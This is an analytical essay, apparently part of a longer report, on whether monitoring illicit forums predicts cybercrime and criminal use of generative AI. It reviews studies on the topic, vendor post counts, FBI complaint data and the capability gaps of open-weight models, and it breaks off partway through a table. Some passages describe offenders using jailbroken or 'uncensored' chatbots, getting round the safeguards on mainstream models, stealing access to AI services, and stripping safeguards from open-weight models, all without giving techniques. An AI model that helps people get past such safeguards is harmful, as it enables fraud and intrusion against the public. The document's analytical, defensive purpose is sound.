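To monitor forums, a threat intelligence company opens accounts on them, passes any required vetting, and runs software that copies new posts. In November 2025 Flare Systems, the Canadian company that supplied data to Dupont and colleagues, collected about 150,000 posts a day from 170 forums and 29 marketplaces. It also collected more than 240 million messages from over 87,000 Telegram channels.

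Forums and markets produce more text than people can read, so researchers filter it with software. In *The Dark Side of the Web*, Schröer, Canevascini and colleagues (2025) started with about 10 million forum posts and chat messages and 120,000 darknet web pages. They dropped anything under seven words, which was mostly replies, and searched the rest for words from two lists. One list held technical terms, such as the names of malware, and required exact matches so that a search for the malware family Anchor would not return longer words that begin the same way. The other held ordinary words, such as "leak" and "password", and allowed some misspelling. About 20 percent of the material passed the filter. The most common subject on forums and chat channels was the sale of accounts and subscriptions.

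Flare's software then translates posts from Russian, Chinese and other languages and summarises long threads in a few sentences. Academic researchers often avoid translation by studying only English posts, as Schröer and colleagues did, and so miss much of the Russian-speaking underground.

Software then classifies each post by the malware, method or target it mentions, but it is still unreliable. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (Bossi, Saccani and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on 105 security reports that experts had labelled. The model found 46 percent of the attack techniques in the reports, and only 19 percent of the techniques it listed were correct. Forum posts are probably harder to classify, because they are full of slang and half-finished thoughts.

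Finally, an analyst has to decide whether the seller is honest, whether the product works and who is in danger. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found only one that measured how often a complete AI system for this work made things up. The rate was 4 percent under favourable conditions. The paper recommends leaving the checking to people, which takes time. Dupont and colleagues searched Flare's archive for talk about malicious uses of AI and kept 163 of the 12,707 threads they found, partly because they had ruled out some subjects.

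### Do forums come before security reports?

Paladini, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *You Might Have Known It Earlier*, compared 88 million posts from 34 forums with about 75,000 news articles and security reports, all from January 2002 to April 2023. For each threat-related term that appeared in both sets, such as a malware name, they measured the time from its first forum post to its first article or report. About 65 percent of the terms appeared on a forum first. For example, forum users were discussing DarkComet, a program for controlling someone else's computer, in 2008. Four years later, it emerged that the Syrian government was using it to spy on activists.

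The lead shrank over the years. For terms that first appeared on forums up to 2012, the median lead was four to nine years, depending on the year. By 2016 the median was negative, meaning reports usually came first. Paladini and colleagues suggest that offenders have moved to other platforms and that security companies have become more watchful.

Part of this decline comes from the method. The reports begin in 2002, so a term first posted in January 2004 could lead them by up to 19 years but lag by no more than two. A term first posted in January 2021 could lead by at most a little over two years and lag by up to 19. If the dates of reports had nothing to do with forums and were evenly spaced over the whole period, the median lead would still fall by one year every year and reach zero in late 2012. The real median reached zero about four years later, so forums probably did lead reports in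 the earlier period, but by less than the published figures suggest.

The comparison also does not measure false alarms, because it covers only terms that appeared in both sources. It leaves out any hacking tool that was advertised but never attracted a security company's attention. A reader in 2008 would have had to pick DarkComet out of all the tools on the forum, most of which have no such history.

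### Predicting attacks on companies

Predicting when a particular company will be attacked is much harder than spotting a new name. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tried to do it in a programme called CAUSE. The programme's manager, Rahmer, set the goal of forecasting and detecting attacks "hours to weeks earlier than existing methods" in *Cyber-Attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE) Program Overview*. Contractors had to issue warnings about real attacks on American organisations that had agreed to take part. SecurityWeek's *U.S Awards Cyber Attack Prediction Program Contract to BAE Systems* reported that BAE's contract was worth $11.4 million. In May 2018, Federal News Network (2018) reported that the researchers thought they had found a way to forecast when and where attacks would arrive.

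The published papers, from CAUSE and from related work, support a more modest conclusion. *Darknet and deepnet mining for proactive cybersecurity threat intelligence* (Nunes and colleagues, 2016) and *Proactive identification of exploits in the wild through vulnerability mentions online* (Almukaynizi and colleagues, 2017) came from a group at Arizona State University. *Predicting Cyber Events by Leveraging Hacker Sentiment* (Deb, Lerman and Ferrara, 2018) used the emotional tone of posts. *Predicting enterprise cyber incidents using social network analysis* (Sarkar, Almukaynizi and colleagues, 2018) studied who replies to whom, and *Mining user interaction patterns in the darkweb to predict enterprise cyber incidents* (Sarkar, Almukaynizi and colleagues, 2019) extended that work.

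| Study | Data | Target | Lead time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunes and colleagues | Hacker forums and darknet markets | Posts and products related to malicious hacking | Not measured | Found 92% of relevant products and 80% of relevant discussions |
| Almukaynizi and colleagues | Mentions of software flaws on darknet sites and security researchers' sites | Whether attackers would exploit a flaw | Not fixed | Caught 90% of exploited flaws, with a 13% false-alarm rate |
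| Deb and colleagues | 432,060 posts from 113 forums | Malware, malicious emails and visits to malicious sites at two defence companies | Up to 30 days | Best method in 15 of 42 tests |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Reply networks in 53 forums | Whether one company would record an attack on a given day | About one to two weeks | For malicious emails, caught 65% of attack days, and 44% of alarms were right |

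Nunes and colleagues' percentages measure how well software recognised hacking content, not whether attacks followed. Their system produced about 305 warnings a week, but they gave only one encouraging example, which is not enough to show that the warnings reliably predict attacks. In April 2015 someone put an exploit for a Windows flaw on sale, and in July the security company FireEye found criminals using that flaw to spread a program that steals banking details.

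Almukaynizi and colleagues compared their predictions with evidence of real attacks, and the predictions easily beat the standard severity score for software flaws. The method did not work well when it was extended to forecast attacks on a company. Deb and colleagues included this extension, a signal called Dark-Mentions, in their comparison. It came first in 1 of the 42 tests, and in that test it issued 15 warnings in a month that had a single event.

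Deb and colleagues used software to score how positive or negative each post was, and averaged the scores for each forum over seven days. They trained their models on attacks up to the end of May 2017 and made predictions for each month from July 2017 to January 2018. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within roughly a day or a day and a half of a real event. For comparison, they ran two simple forecasts based only on the company's past attacks, one of which accounted for the day of the week.

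Each of the 42 tests covered one company, one type of event and one month. Deb and colleagues' tables show that the two plain forecasts were best in 23 tests and forum sentiment in 15, though the researchers present the 15 as a success. The sentiment models won 11 of the 18 tests from July to September, but only 4 of the 24 after that. For malicious emails at one company, the researchers attributed the decline to important forums going offline. Choosing a forum to follow would also have been difficult, because in the malware tests at the same company, sentiment won in July, September and November with a different forum each time.

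Sarkar and colleagues looked for "experts", meaning users who mention widely discussed software flaws and attract plenty of replies. Their idea was that an attack is more likely after these people start paying attention to other users' posts. They judged their models by the F1 score, which combines precision (P, the share of alarms that are right) with recall (R, the share of attack days caught):

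F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The paper's best single measure had an F1 score of 0.53 for malicious emails, against 0.34 to 0.37 for random guessing. Counting the threads on the forums each day scored 0.50. Raising an alarm every day would have scored 0.52, with a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 1, because the company recorded malicious emails on 32 of the 92 days in the test period.

The network model's alarms were right 44 percent of the time, while an alarm raised every day would have been right 35 percent of the time. The model did better in weeks with more than five attacks, where its best score was 0.67, but a company can't know in advance which weeks those will be. One of the researchers worked for Cyber Reconnaissance, the company that supplied the forum data, so the team had some stake in the results.

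These tests used records of past attacks, so they can't show whether a company that received the warnings could have prevented anything. A forecast that malicious email will probably arrive next Tuesday gives a security team little to do beyond what it should already be doing every day.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector's alerts are usually wrong when the event it looks for is rare. Suppose a company collects 1,000 signals from forums, and 10 of them precede serious harm. Its detector catches 80 percent of those 10 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 990. That produces 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so about 7 percent of the 107 alerts are correct.

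In general, if p is the base rate, s is the share of real cases the detector catches and f is its false-alarm rate, then:

share of alerts that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

If the detector caught all 10 real cases, the share of alerts that are real would rise only to 9 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent instead would raise it to 45 percent. This is a reason to work on checking alerts before collecting from more forums.

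If attackers exploit 2 percent of software flaws, Almukaynizi and colleagues' detector would correctly flag 18 of every 1,000 flaws and wrongly flag 127, so about 12 percent of its alerts would be right. In Deb and colleagues' results, the best sentiment model issued 37 warnings for one company in January 2018, when that company recorded a single malware event.

Whether 7 percent is good enough depends on what the alert is for. There are about 13 alerts for each real case, so acting on all of them is worthwhile if the harm prevented would cost more than 13 times as much as one response. Resetting some passwords could easily meet that test, but restricting a useful product because of a forum thread almost certainly would not.

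False alarms are hard to count. If a company fixes a flaw after an alert and no attack comes, nobody can tell whether the alert prevented an attack or was wrong.

### New drugs

The European Union has run an early warning system for new drugs since 1997, and it depends much less on what people say than forum monitoring does. National laboratories analyse drugs seized by police and customs, along with samples from hospital patients and people who have died. When a laboratory finds a substance that is new to Europe, its government informs the EU's drugs agency in Lisbon, which alerts the other countries. If evidence of harm builds up, the agency assesses the risk and the EU can ban the substance.

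The system has given some useful warnings. It received its first formal notice of mephedrone, a stimulant, in March 2008, roughly two years before the harm showed up in official statistics. In the British Crime Survey for 2010/11, 4.4 percent of people aged 16 to 24 in England and Wales said they had used the drug in the past year, about as many as had used powder cocaine. Britain did not ban mephedrone until April 2010, and the EU followed that December.

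The response was quicker with isotonitazene, an opioid much stronger than heroin. European laboratories identified it early, in 2019, and the EU banned it in 2020. But the ban covered only that compound, and suppliers then turned to chemically related drugs. By 2023, drugs of this family, the nitazenes, were involved in nearly half of Estonia's drug deaths.

By the end of 2024 the agency was monitoring more than 1,000 substances. It has carried out full risk assessments on only a few dozen, so by that rough measure only a few percent of new substances signal serious trouble. That rate is no better than the imaginary detector's above. But the laboratory has the substance itself, so there is no doubt that it exists, and keeping it on a watch list takes little effort.

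Online monitoring produces longer lists that are harder to check. In 2008 and 2009, an EU-funded project called Psychonaut searched about 200 websites and recorded more than 400 drugs and products. The official system received notice of 37 new substances over the same two years. The website list included brand names and older drugs, so the extra entries were not all false alarms, but somebody would have had to sort through them.

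Darknet markets have not clearly given early warning of drug deaths. A study in *The BMJ* (Martin et al., 2018) examined opioid sales on 31 darknet markets. Among the prescription opioids it tracked, fentanyl was the least purchased in July 2014 and the second most purchased two years later. But American deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, had already risen from about 3,100 in 2013 to 5,500 in 2014, so fentanyl's rise on darknet markets at best coincided with the rise in deaths. However, the study was investigating the effects of tighter prescribing rules, and one designed to test for lead time might find it for other drugs.

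### What monitors miss

Much of the valuable information never reaches an open forum. Paladini and colleagues found that the number of forum posts had fallen since early 2022, and they suspect that users moved to Telegram and similar apps. People who do advertise on forums hold back details. According to SC Media UK, sellers of access to a hacked company often give only its industry and approximate revenue, so an analyst usually has to contact the seller to identify the victim.

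Some people on forums are police officers or security researchers rather than offenders. An FBI agent, Keith Mularski, helped to run the card-fraud forum DarkMarket until it closed in 2008. Sophos' *Musings of a Dark Web Newbie* says that the company's researchers "monitor and participate in underground forums". An apparent surge of interest in a new tool may therefore come partly from police and analysts, as well as from sellers praising their own products under other names.

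When the police close a forum, discussion of a crime can drop sharply even though the crime is just as common as before. The discussion may then reappear on a site the monitoring company has not found yet. Ricaldi and colleagues describe dark web platforms as constantly shutting down, rebranding or moving. A count of posts over several years is hard to interpret unless the analyst knows which sites went missing and when.

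Government hackers have little reason to post on forums, so forum monitoring can miss the tools they develop. The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers, and a hacking group leaked it in April 2017. The next month, it was an essential part of the WannaCry ransomware attack, one of the most damaging of the decade. Paladini and colleagues found no trace on the forums of the flaw behind EternalBlue before it became public knowledge.

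Defenders of monitoring can reply that forecasting is not its main purpose. If a company's stolen passwords go on sale, the company may still have time to change them before a buyer uses them. Practitioners make this case in SC Media UK, and it is a good one, but it supports a narrower claim than the fourth premise. Finding its passwords on a market helps a company limit a theft that has already happened, but doesn't help it predict what new kind of crime will be common in five years.

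### Bots that ask questions

Another reply is that monitors should ask questions instead of only reading posts. Bossi and colleagues built DarkBot, a system of 11 AI agents that together choose a thread, decide what to ask and rewrite the question in forum slang. To test it, the researchers wrote 20 opening posts and published each on both BlackHatWorld and Dread. DarkBot joined the discussion on only one of the two forums.

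After seven days, the threads with DarkBot contained 223 items of intelligence from other users, such as the names of tools or techniques, and the matching threads contained 154. Bossi and colleagues report an average gain of 3.85 items per thread, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.37 to 7.38, although their totals imply a gain of 3.45. Either way, the effect is probably real but could be very small, and collecting more names does not necessarily improve warnings.

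The researchers also let DarkBot join 104 existing conversations, and no forum banned it. Some of the answers were useful. One user said he had already tested a method of disabling security software that had become public only a month earlier. Another described the contents of a stolen database and confirmed that the thief could still get into it. But many threads yielded nothing useful. On Dread, the bot received a reply in only 16 of the 57 conversations.

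DarkBot does not tell people that it is a bot or ask them to consent to the experiment. Bossi and colleagues argue that asking for consent was impractical and would have undermined the study. Their university's ethics committee approved it, and the team set limits: the system stops if somebody suspects it, avoids subjects such as drugs and weapons, and stays out of private chats and any forum that requires payment or an invitation. These rules are sensible, but they exclude the places where the most useful conversations are probably moving. One user was willing to name his tools, but only in a private chat, which the bot was not allowed to join.

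Wider use of such systems could make forum evidence less reliable for everyone else. The matched test alone put 40 invented posts on two forums, and anyone measuring interest in those topics that week would have counted them. If a dozen security companies ran similar bots, some would also collect replies from other companies' bots.

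## What illicit forums have shown about generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so researchers can measure from that date how soon offenders took an interest in generative AI. Three academic studies published in 2026 looked for that interest on illicit forums, using data that end between July 2025 and January 2026. Security companies have published much larger counts, some more recent.

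### Spam, bots and simple fraud

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels, for words such as "Claude", "prompt" and "model". They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Many had little to do with AI, because "model" and "prompt" are ordinary words and the search returned a whole thread if any post in it matched.

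Software then grouped the threads by subject into 122 topics, 11 of which the researchers judged to be about AI. They never counted more than 100 threads a month in these topics. This is an undercount, because when they checked six boards devoted to AI, the software had not assigned 43.7 percent of the threads to any topic. If it missed the same share everywhere, the peak would still be below 180 threads a month. A bigger drawback for early warning is that the software needed at least ten similar threads to form a topic, so it would tend to discard the first threads about a new kind of crime, when a warning would be most useful.

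The researchers also read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 600 in random samples, and a language model picked the other 2,603 as being about "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain words and letting AI write it. The model's selection made coding look like forum members' main use of AI, but the random samples showed that other uses were far more common. A security company that uses AI to pick out threads could make the same mistake, because the software returns only the kinds of threads it is told to find.

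Most successful uses were in schemes that were already automated and earned little from each attempt. Forum members used AI to mass-produce blog posts that attract search traffic and advertising money, write e-books, make social media bots look human and keep up conversations in romance scams. Even these took a lot of manual editing. Skilled programmers saved some time on routine code, while beginners did better with ready-made scripts. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a software flaw, and no serious malware on sale with AI built in.

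They argue that if AI had helped offenders a great deal, sellers would have been advertising tools and guides, as they did after earlier advances. This is reasonable for crimes that depend on buying and selling, but a ransomware gang with its own programmers has no need to advertise. People may also discuss a method less because it works. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined steadily, and the researchers suspect that people no longer needed to ask about the methods because they had started to work.

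### Criminal chatbots

The best-known AI products on the forums are chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safeguards, with names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. They received a lot of press coverage, but there is little evidence that people used them. Hughes and colleagues never found as many as 25 threads discussing WormGPT, and most talk about such products was speculation and requests for free access. The apparent developers of one much-reported chatbot eventually admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT, or from the free model their product was built on. Dupont and colleagues found 27 of these products in 50 threads, but 21 of the products came up only once or twice. Some forum members dismissed the best-known ones as scams.

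Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026) takes the products more seriously. Group-IB, which sells threat intelligence, identified at least three active sellers, who charged $30 to $200 a month and probably had more than 1,000 users between them. A thousand subscribers would pay the sellers a combined $30,000 to $200,000 a month. That is a small trade, although the customers could do damage far exceeding that amount.

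Hughes and colleagues report that interest in these products fell from early 2024, as forum members tried to get round the safeguards on mainstream models instead. From late 2024 members complained that most of their methods stopped working within about a week, which the researchers consider good evidence that safeguards slow offenders down. Yet SiliconANGLE's *Malicious AI tool mentions surge 200% across dark web channels in 2024* (2025) reported that the security company KELA had counted a large increase in mentions of malicious AI tools over the same year. Both could be true, because mentions increase whenever sellers advertise more, whether or not anybody buys. New products also keep appearing. Paganini's *DIG AI* (2025) reported that the security company Resecurity had seen growing use of a criminal chatbot on Tor late that year.

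WormGPT's appearance in 2023 showed that offenders wanted AI without safeguards, but they did not get it mainly from specialist criminal sellers. Of the threads that Dupont and colleagues studied, 32 mention ChatGPT and 13 mention WormGPT.

### A proposal for live warnings

The 163 threads that Dupont and colleagues studied date from January to July 2025 and contain 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. The researchers concluded that offenders were still at the stage of "experimental curiosity". A small core discussed new uses for AI, such as coaching scammers during phone calls or negotiating with ransomware victims. Others thought AI wrote poor code, or feared that AI companies were passing their conversations to the police.

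The researchers propose live monitoring as an early warning system that would automatically pick out the people and posts most likely to lead to new criminal uses of AI. But they did not check whether any idea in their threads later led to a crime, so they cannot say how much warning the system would give or how often it would be wrong. It could also need a lot of human checking, since they kept only about one in 78 of the threads they reviewed, though this was partly because they excluded some subjects.

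The study excluded two subjects that matter for forecasting harm. The researchers left out AI pornography and fake intimate images because the discussions came mostly from low-level forums and seemed peripheral to their question. That was defensible in a study of how cybercriminals adopt technology, but the early history of deepfakes suggests that a warning system should be especially careful not to ignore them. The researchers also left out discussions of using AI to make money from cryptocurrency, because these seemed to be attempts by scammers to cheat other offenders. But investment fraud, much of it involving cryptocurrency, is one of the costliest crimes that ordinary people report.

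One of the three researchers works for Flare, which sells forum monitoring and supplied the data. The proposal for more monitoring suits the company, but the finding that few offenders had made much progress with AI does not help its sales, so there is little reason to suspect that finding of bias.

### Hackers first, launderers later?

*All the Pieces Matter!* examines 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments in nine communities on Dread, from February 2018 to January 2026. The researchers assigned each community to a stage of fraud and searched for 32 AI-related expressions. These appeared in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30 percent of the total, and 62 percent of the matches were in the hacking community.

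| Stage | Subject of the communities | AI mentions before ChatGPT | AI mentions after | Share of all content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking | 14 | 668 | 1.04% |
| Acquisition | Stolen cards, card skimmers | 6 | 90 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods, refund scams | 58 | 228 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Fake IDs, forged documents | 5 | 25 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks | 0 | 3 | 0.05% |
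| Extraction | Money laundering | 0 | 5 | 0.04% |

The researchers call the first three stages upstream, because members mainly share knowledge there, and the last three downstream. They claim that new capabilities appear upstream long before reaching the people who empty accounts and launder money, so watching the upstream communities gives early warning. Their preliminary estimate of the lead time is 18 months from ChatGPT's release to the first AI mention in the banking community, and 27 months to the first in the laundering community.

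Those two lags depend on three mentions and five mentions. With so few, a late start can happen by chance. If n mentions fall independently and evenly over T months, the chance that none appears in the first t months is:

P = ((T − t) / T)^n

The study counts 35 months after ChatGPT's release. For the banking community, the chance of a lag of at least 18 months arising by luck is (17/35)³, or about 0.11, so luck could easily explain the lag. For the laundering community's lag, the chance is (8/35)⁵, or less than 0.001. Counting to January 2026 gives 38 months and raises the chances to about 0.15 and 0.002. The laundering lag therefore looks real, if the assumptions behind the formula hold.

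These assumptions may not hold. If talk about AI was growing, late mentions would be more likely in every community. Hughes and colleagues found such growth on other forums for Claude and Gemini, though not for ChatGPT. If mentions on Dread rose in a straight line from zero over the 35 months, the chance of so late a start would be about 0.40 for the banking community and 0.01 for the laundering one. The mentions may not be independent either. All five in the laundering community were in comments, not opening posts, so several could belong to the same conversation. If all five did, they would count as one observation, and the chance of so late a start would be 8/35, or 0.23.

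The banking and laundering communities are also small. If their members had mentioned AI as often as members of the stolen-card communities, which count as upstream, there would have been about 6 mentions in the banking community and 11 in the laundering one. There were 3 and 5, and those differences are too small to support a theory of how crime spreads.

The forgery communities fit the claim worst. They count as downstream, but before ChatGPT their members were already mentioning AI about as often as members of the fraud-methods communities. This makes sense because image generators are useful for forging documents. People probably talk about AI sooner when it helps with their own work, whatever stage of a fraud that work belongs to.

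The researchers did not follow any particular tool or method from one community to another. A hacker's post asking whether ChatGPT can fix a script adds to the count, but it doesn't help predict money laundering. The study shows convincingly that people interested in computers talked most about AI. Showing that hackers' discussions predict what launderers do would require dated examples of a technique that hackers discussed and launderers later used.

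### From 163 threads to 22 million posts

The largest count comes from Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). The company, which sells threat intelligence, says it captured more than 22 million posts discussing or advertising AI for criminal purposes in the first half of 2026. The largest academic total is more than 200 times smaller, mainly because the researchers counted different things in different places.

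| Source | What it counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues | Threads about criminal uses of AI, after exclusions | January to July 2025 | 163 |
| *All the Pieces Matter!* | Posts and comments with an AI term in nine communities | February 2018 to January 2026 | 1,102 |
| Group-IB | New threads with an AI keyword in the title | 2025 | 23,621 |
| Hughes and colleagues | Threads with a keyword anywhere in them | November 2022 to December 2025 | 97,895 |
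| Flashpoint | Posts that discuss or advertise AI for crime | January to June 2026 | Over 22 million |

Group-IB reported in a press release that posts about AI had seen a "371% surge" since 2019 and that AI abuse "dominated dark web discussions" in 2025. The percentage is correct, but nearly all the growth came in 2023. The company counted 24,084 new threads that year, 26,134 in 2024 and 23,621 in 2025. The release also gives the increase in replies as 1,199 percent, but the 2025 total is 1,199 percent of the 2019 total, so the increase is 1,099 percent.

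A keyword in a title is also weak evidence that a thread concerns crime. Between January 2021 and late 2025, Group-IB found only 251 posts that shared or sold ways around the safeguards on OpenAI's models. In its white paper, Group-IB nevertheless tells security managers that dark web monitoring, which it sells, is "no longer optional".

Flashpoint used language-processing software to find its 22 million posts. It names Telegram as the most common platform for criminal AI tools, followed by Reddit, GitHub and Pastebin, which are ordinary websites with many lawful users. It also describes heavy spamming, which could greatly inflate the total. If a seller posted the same advert three times a day in 200 channels, that would make about 109,000 posts in six months, so roughly 200 such sellers could produce all 22 million. Flashpoint (2026) called the posts "discussions" in its press release, a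 word that suggests people were replying to each other.

The company's other figures are hard to reconcile. Flashpoint (2026) had earlier reported that mentions jumped from 362,000 in November 2025 to over 6 million in December, and took this as a sign that criminals were moving from experiments to working systems. A sixteenfold rise in one month is more likely to reflect a burst of spam or a change in what the company collects. Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* gives Flashpoint's total for 2025 as more than 1.5 billion and says activity peaked in December. But twelve months at December's level would total only about 72 million, so the two figures cannot be counts of the same thing. The later count of 22 million posts in six months averages about 3.7 million a month, so if it is comparable with December's figure, activity fell after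 December.

Not every security company reports a surge. Early in 2025, Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train yet* reported fewer than 150 posts about AI language models in a year on a prominent Russian-language forum, compared with more than 1,000 about cryptocurrency. This is more informative than a large total of AI posts alone, because it compares AI with another subject on the same forum over the same period.

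### After January 2026

AI models have become much more capable since the period covered by the academic data, and Hughes and colleagues warned that 2026 might bring a major criminal innovation. Later evidence from the forums comes from security companies and is mixed.

Some security companies' findings agree with those of the academics. In June, the Russian company BI.ZONE found at least seven forums with threads about AI-powered attacks, but its *Dark AI* (2026) concluded that offenders could not yet fully automate an attack. ReliaQuest, another security company, found that most offenders abuse existing models instead of building their own, and that they discuss specialist criminal chatbots less often than before.

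Flashpoint disagrees about how far offenders have come, saying that many now run ready-made models on their own computers and no longer need to ask for help on public forums. Its *AI Threat Report* (2026) also describes rapid growth in AI-related discussion in October. The Google Threat Intelligence Group, which can observe misuse of Google's own models, reported that attackers were becoming more productive in late 2025.

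The shift to private computers is plausible, because an offender can download an open-weight model without speaking to anyone. Such a shift would weaken the argument that real progress would have shown up on the forums. It would also weaken Flashpoint's case for buying its closed-forum intelligence to follow the development of criminal AI, because the company can't see activity on offenders' own computers any better than its competitors can.

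The academics' doubts about specialist criminal chatbots still look justified at the end of 2026. Their finding that AI gives most offenders little help is much less secure, because it describes what people could do with models from 2025 and earlier. A lack of discussion on forums is also now weaker evidence that newer models have made no difference.

### What victims told the FBI

According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, the FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. The 22,364 AI-related complaints made up about 2 percent of the total, and their $893 million in losses made up about 4 percent.

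These shares could be too low or too high. The FBI counted complaints that "contained references to" AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Victims who never realised that a voice was cloned or that a chatbot had written the messages would not mention AI. But victims who were promised huge profits from a non-existent "AI trading system" would naturally mention it, even if the fraudster had used no AI.

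The second problem could be large, because investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, according to SecureWorld's article *FBI*. That is about 7 percent of the $8.648 billion that Americans reported losing to all investment fraud. The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints, probably because victims of investment fraud lose so much.

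With only one year of figures, nobody can tell how fast AI-related losses are growing or whether forum activity rose before they did. The FBI's next report will allow a first comparison, but the count could rise because victims are more aware of AI, even if fraudsters use it no more than before.

### Did the forums lead?

General interest in AI rose on the forums when it rose among the public. Replies in the AI threads Group-IB tracked increased from 43,516 in 2022 to 315,650 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. On Dread, AI was mentioned about 20 times as often each month after the release as before it. Offenders were reacting to the same popular new product as everyone else, so this measure is a coincident indicator rather than a leading one.

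The timing differs for particular harms:

| Harm | Forum evidence | Evidence of harm | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nude images | A seller offered them for $1 each in the second quarter of 2023 | DeepNude in 2019; a sharp rise in South Korean police cases in 2024 | Ahead of the police figures, but years behind the first app |
| Deepfake fraud against companies | Mostly talk about news reports | The Arup fraud in January 2024 | Behind |
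| AI-related investment fraud | Some experiments with cryptocurrency scams | $632 million in reported losses in 2025 | Unknown, because the FBI has no earlier figures |
| AI-written spam | Discussion peaked early, then declined | No official count | Unknown |
| AI-assisted hacking | Much speculation and little working code by the end of 2025 | Google's observations in late 2025 | Behind, at least on open forums |

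Deepfake fraud is the clearest case of the forums failing to give early warning, and the cybersecurity press was a better source. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members discussed cloned voices and faked video mostly after reading about them in that press. They suspect that more professional groups commit these frauds and have no need to discuss them in public.

The $1 nude images were a more useful signal, because the seller was already offering a working service that harmed real people. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of such services as a rough measure of how well AI companies' safeguards work. Prices would be harder to inflate with spam than post counts, but tracking them would not reveal whether a mainstream product had started making the images for free.

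## Other sources of warning and what a working system would need

The fifth premise, that AI spreads among offenders as earlier technologies did, is partly true. Most offenders still wait for someone to package the difficult part, but they can get new abilities much sooner than before, and different people can see them doing it.

### Hosted and downloadable models

Criminal use of Tor took about six years to become routine, partly because people had to hear about the software, install it and learn to use it. Most people use AI through a website or an app while the model runs on its developer's computers, which removes most of that work. A new version can reach all its users on the day of release, so an offender who already uses a chatbot to write phishing emails gets whatever else the new version can do without having to adopt anything.

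It also leaves the developer in control. The company can look for suspicious requests, refuse them, close accounts and withdraw the model, which nobody could do with bitcoin or PGP. Offenders have found ways round these controls. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes an Amazon investigation into groups that stole credentials for AI services and used those services to search for more credentials.

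Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are more like PGP. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once developers publish a model's weights, they permanently lose the ability to monitor its users or withdraw it. Users can also remove the model's safeguards.

Packaging a technique into an easy-to-use tool matters as much as it ever did. In August 2026 a Chinese engineer released Artex on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, as a tool for security testing. The free software lets a language model plan and carry out an intrusion with little human help. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the FBI's November alert, dates the first misuse to August as well, so criminals took it up within weeks. According to the FBI, Artex allows people with minimal technical expertise to run complex attacks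 on several targets at once. FakeApp had made face-swapping accessible to non-experts in roughly the same way.

### The open-weight gap

In July 2026 AISI estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks and looked for an earlier closed model that had done about as well. The gap is the time between the two release dates. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. On simulated company networks it matched only Opus 4.5, from the previous November, a gap of almost seven months. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

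In the latest estimate, from 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, used a different index from the July estimate, so the two results don't show that the gap has since widened. Some other tests suggest a longer gap. *How far behind are open models?* found 8 to 10 months on private tests of various abilities but only 4 to 6 on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to public tests. FutureSearch reports that CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, compared with five months on AISI's hacking tasks.

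Adding the gap of six or seven months to the date of a test result gives an estimate of when a model that nobody can switch off might match it. Claude Mythos Preview made a large advance in hacking in April 2026, so such a model might do the same in October or November. AISI was testing the much stronger GPT-6 Astra by late September, which gives roughly April 2027. These estimates don't depend on offenders discussing their plans, and sellers can't make the dates earlier by posting spam. AISI calls the gap a "preparation time" for defenders.

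The clock is rough. AISI warns that the past gap does not show whether open-weight models will match the jump of April 2026. A gap in months can also hide a growing gap in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of hacking task a model can reliably complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 6.5 months ahead can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

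2^(6.5 / 4.7) ≈ 2.6

With AISI's previous doubling time of eight months, the factor would be only about 1.8.

Offenders also care about price. AISI calculated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The FBI examined Artex installations under attackers' control and found that cheap DeepSeek models dominated. Ordinary offenders may therefore reach a given ability later than the clock indicates, because they are not using the best open-weight model. People who get past a hosted model's safeguards, or steal access to it, will reach that ability sooner.

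The idea of a clock has had one partial test. Mythos Preview's result came in April, and *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency blamed hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The timing fits, though the rise came slightly early. But the NCSC added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The harm came from doing familiar things cheaply and persistently, which models much weaker than Mythos Preview could do.

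### Forums and four other sources

| Source | What it can show | How early | Who controls it | Did forums show the ability first? |
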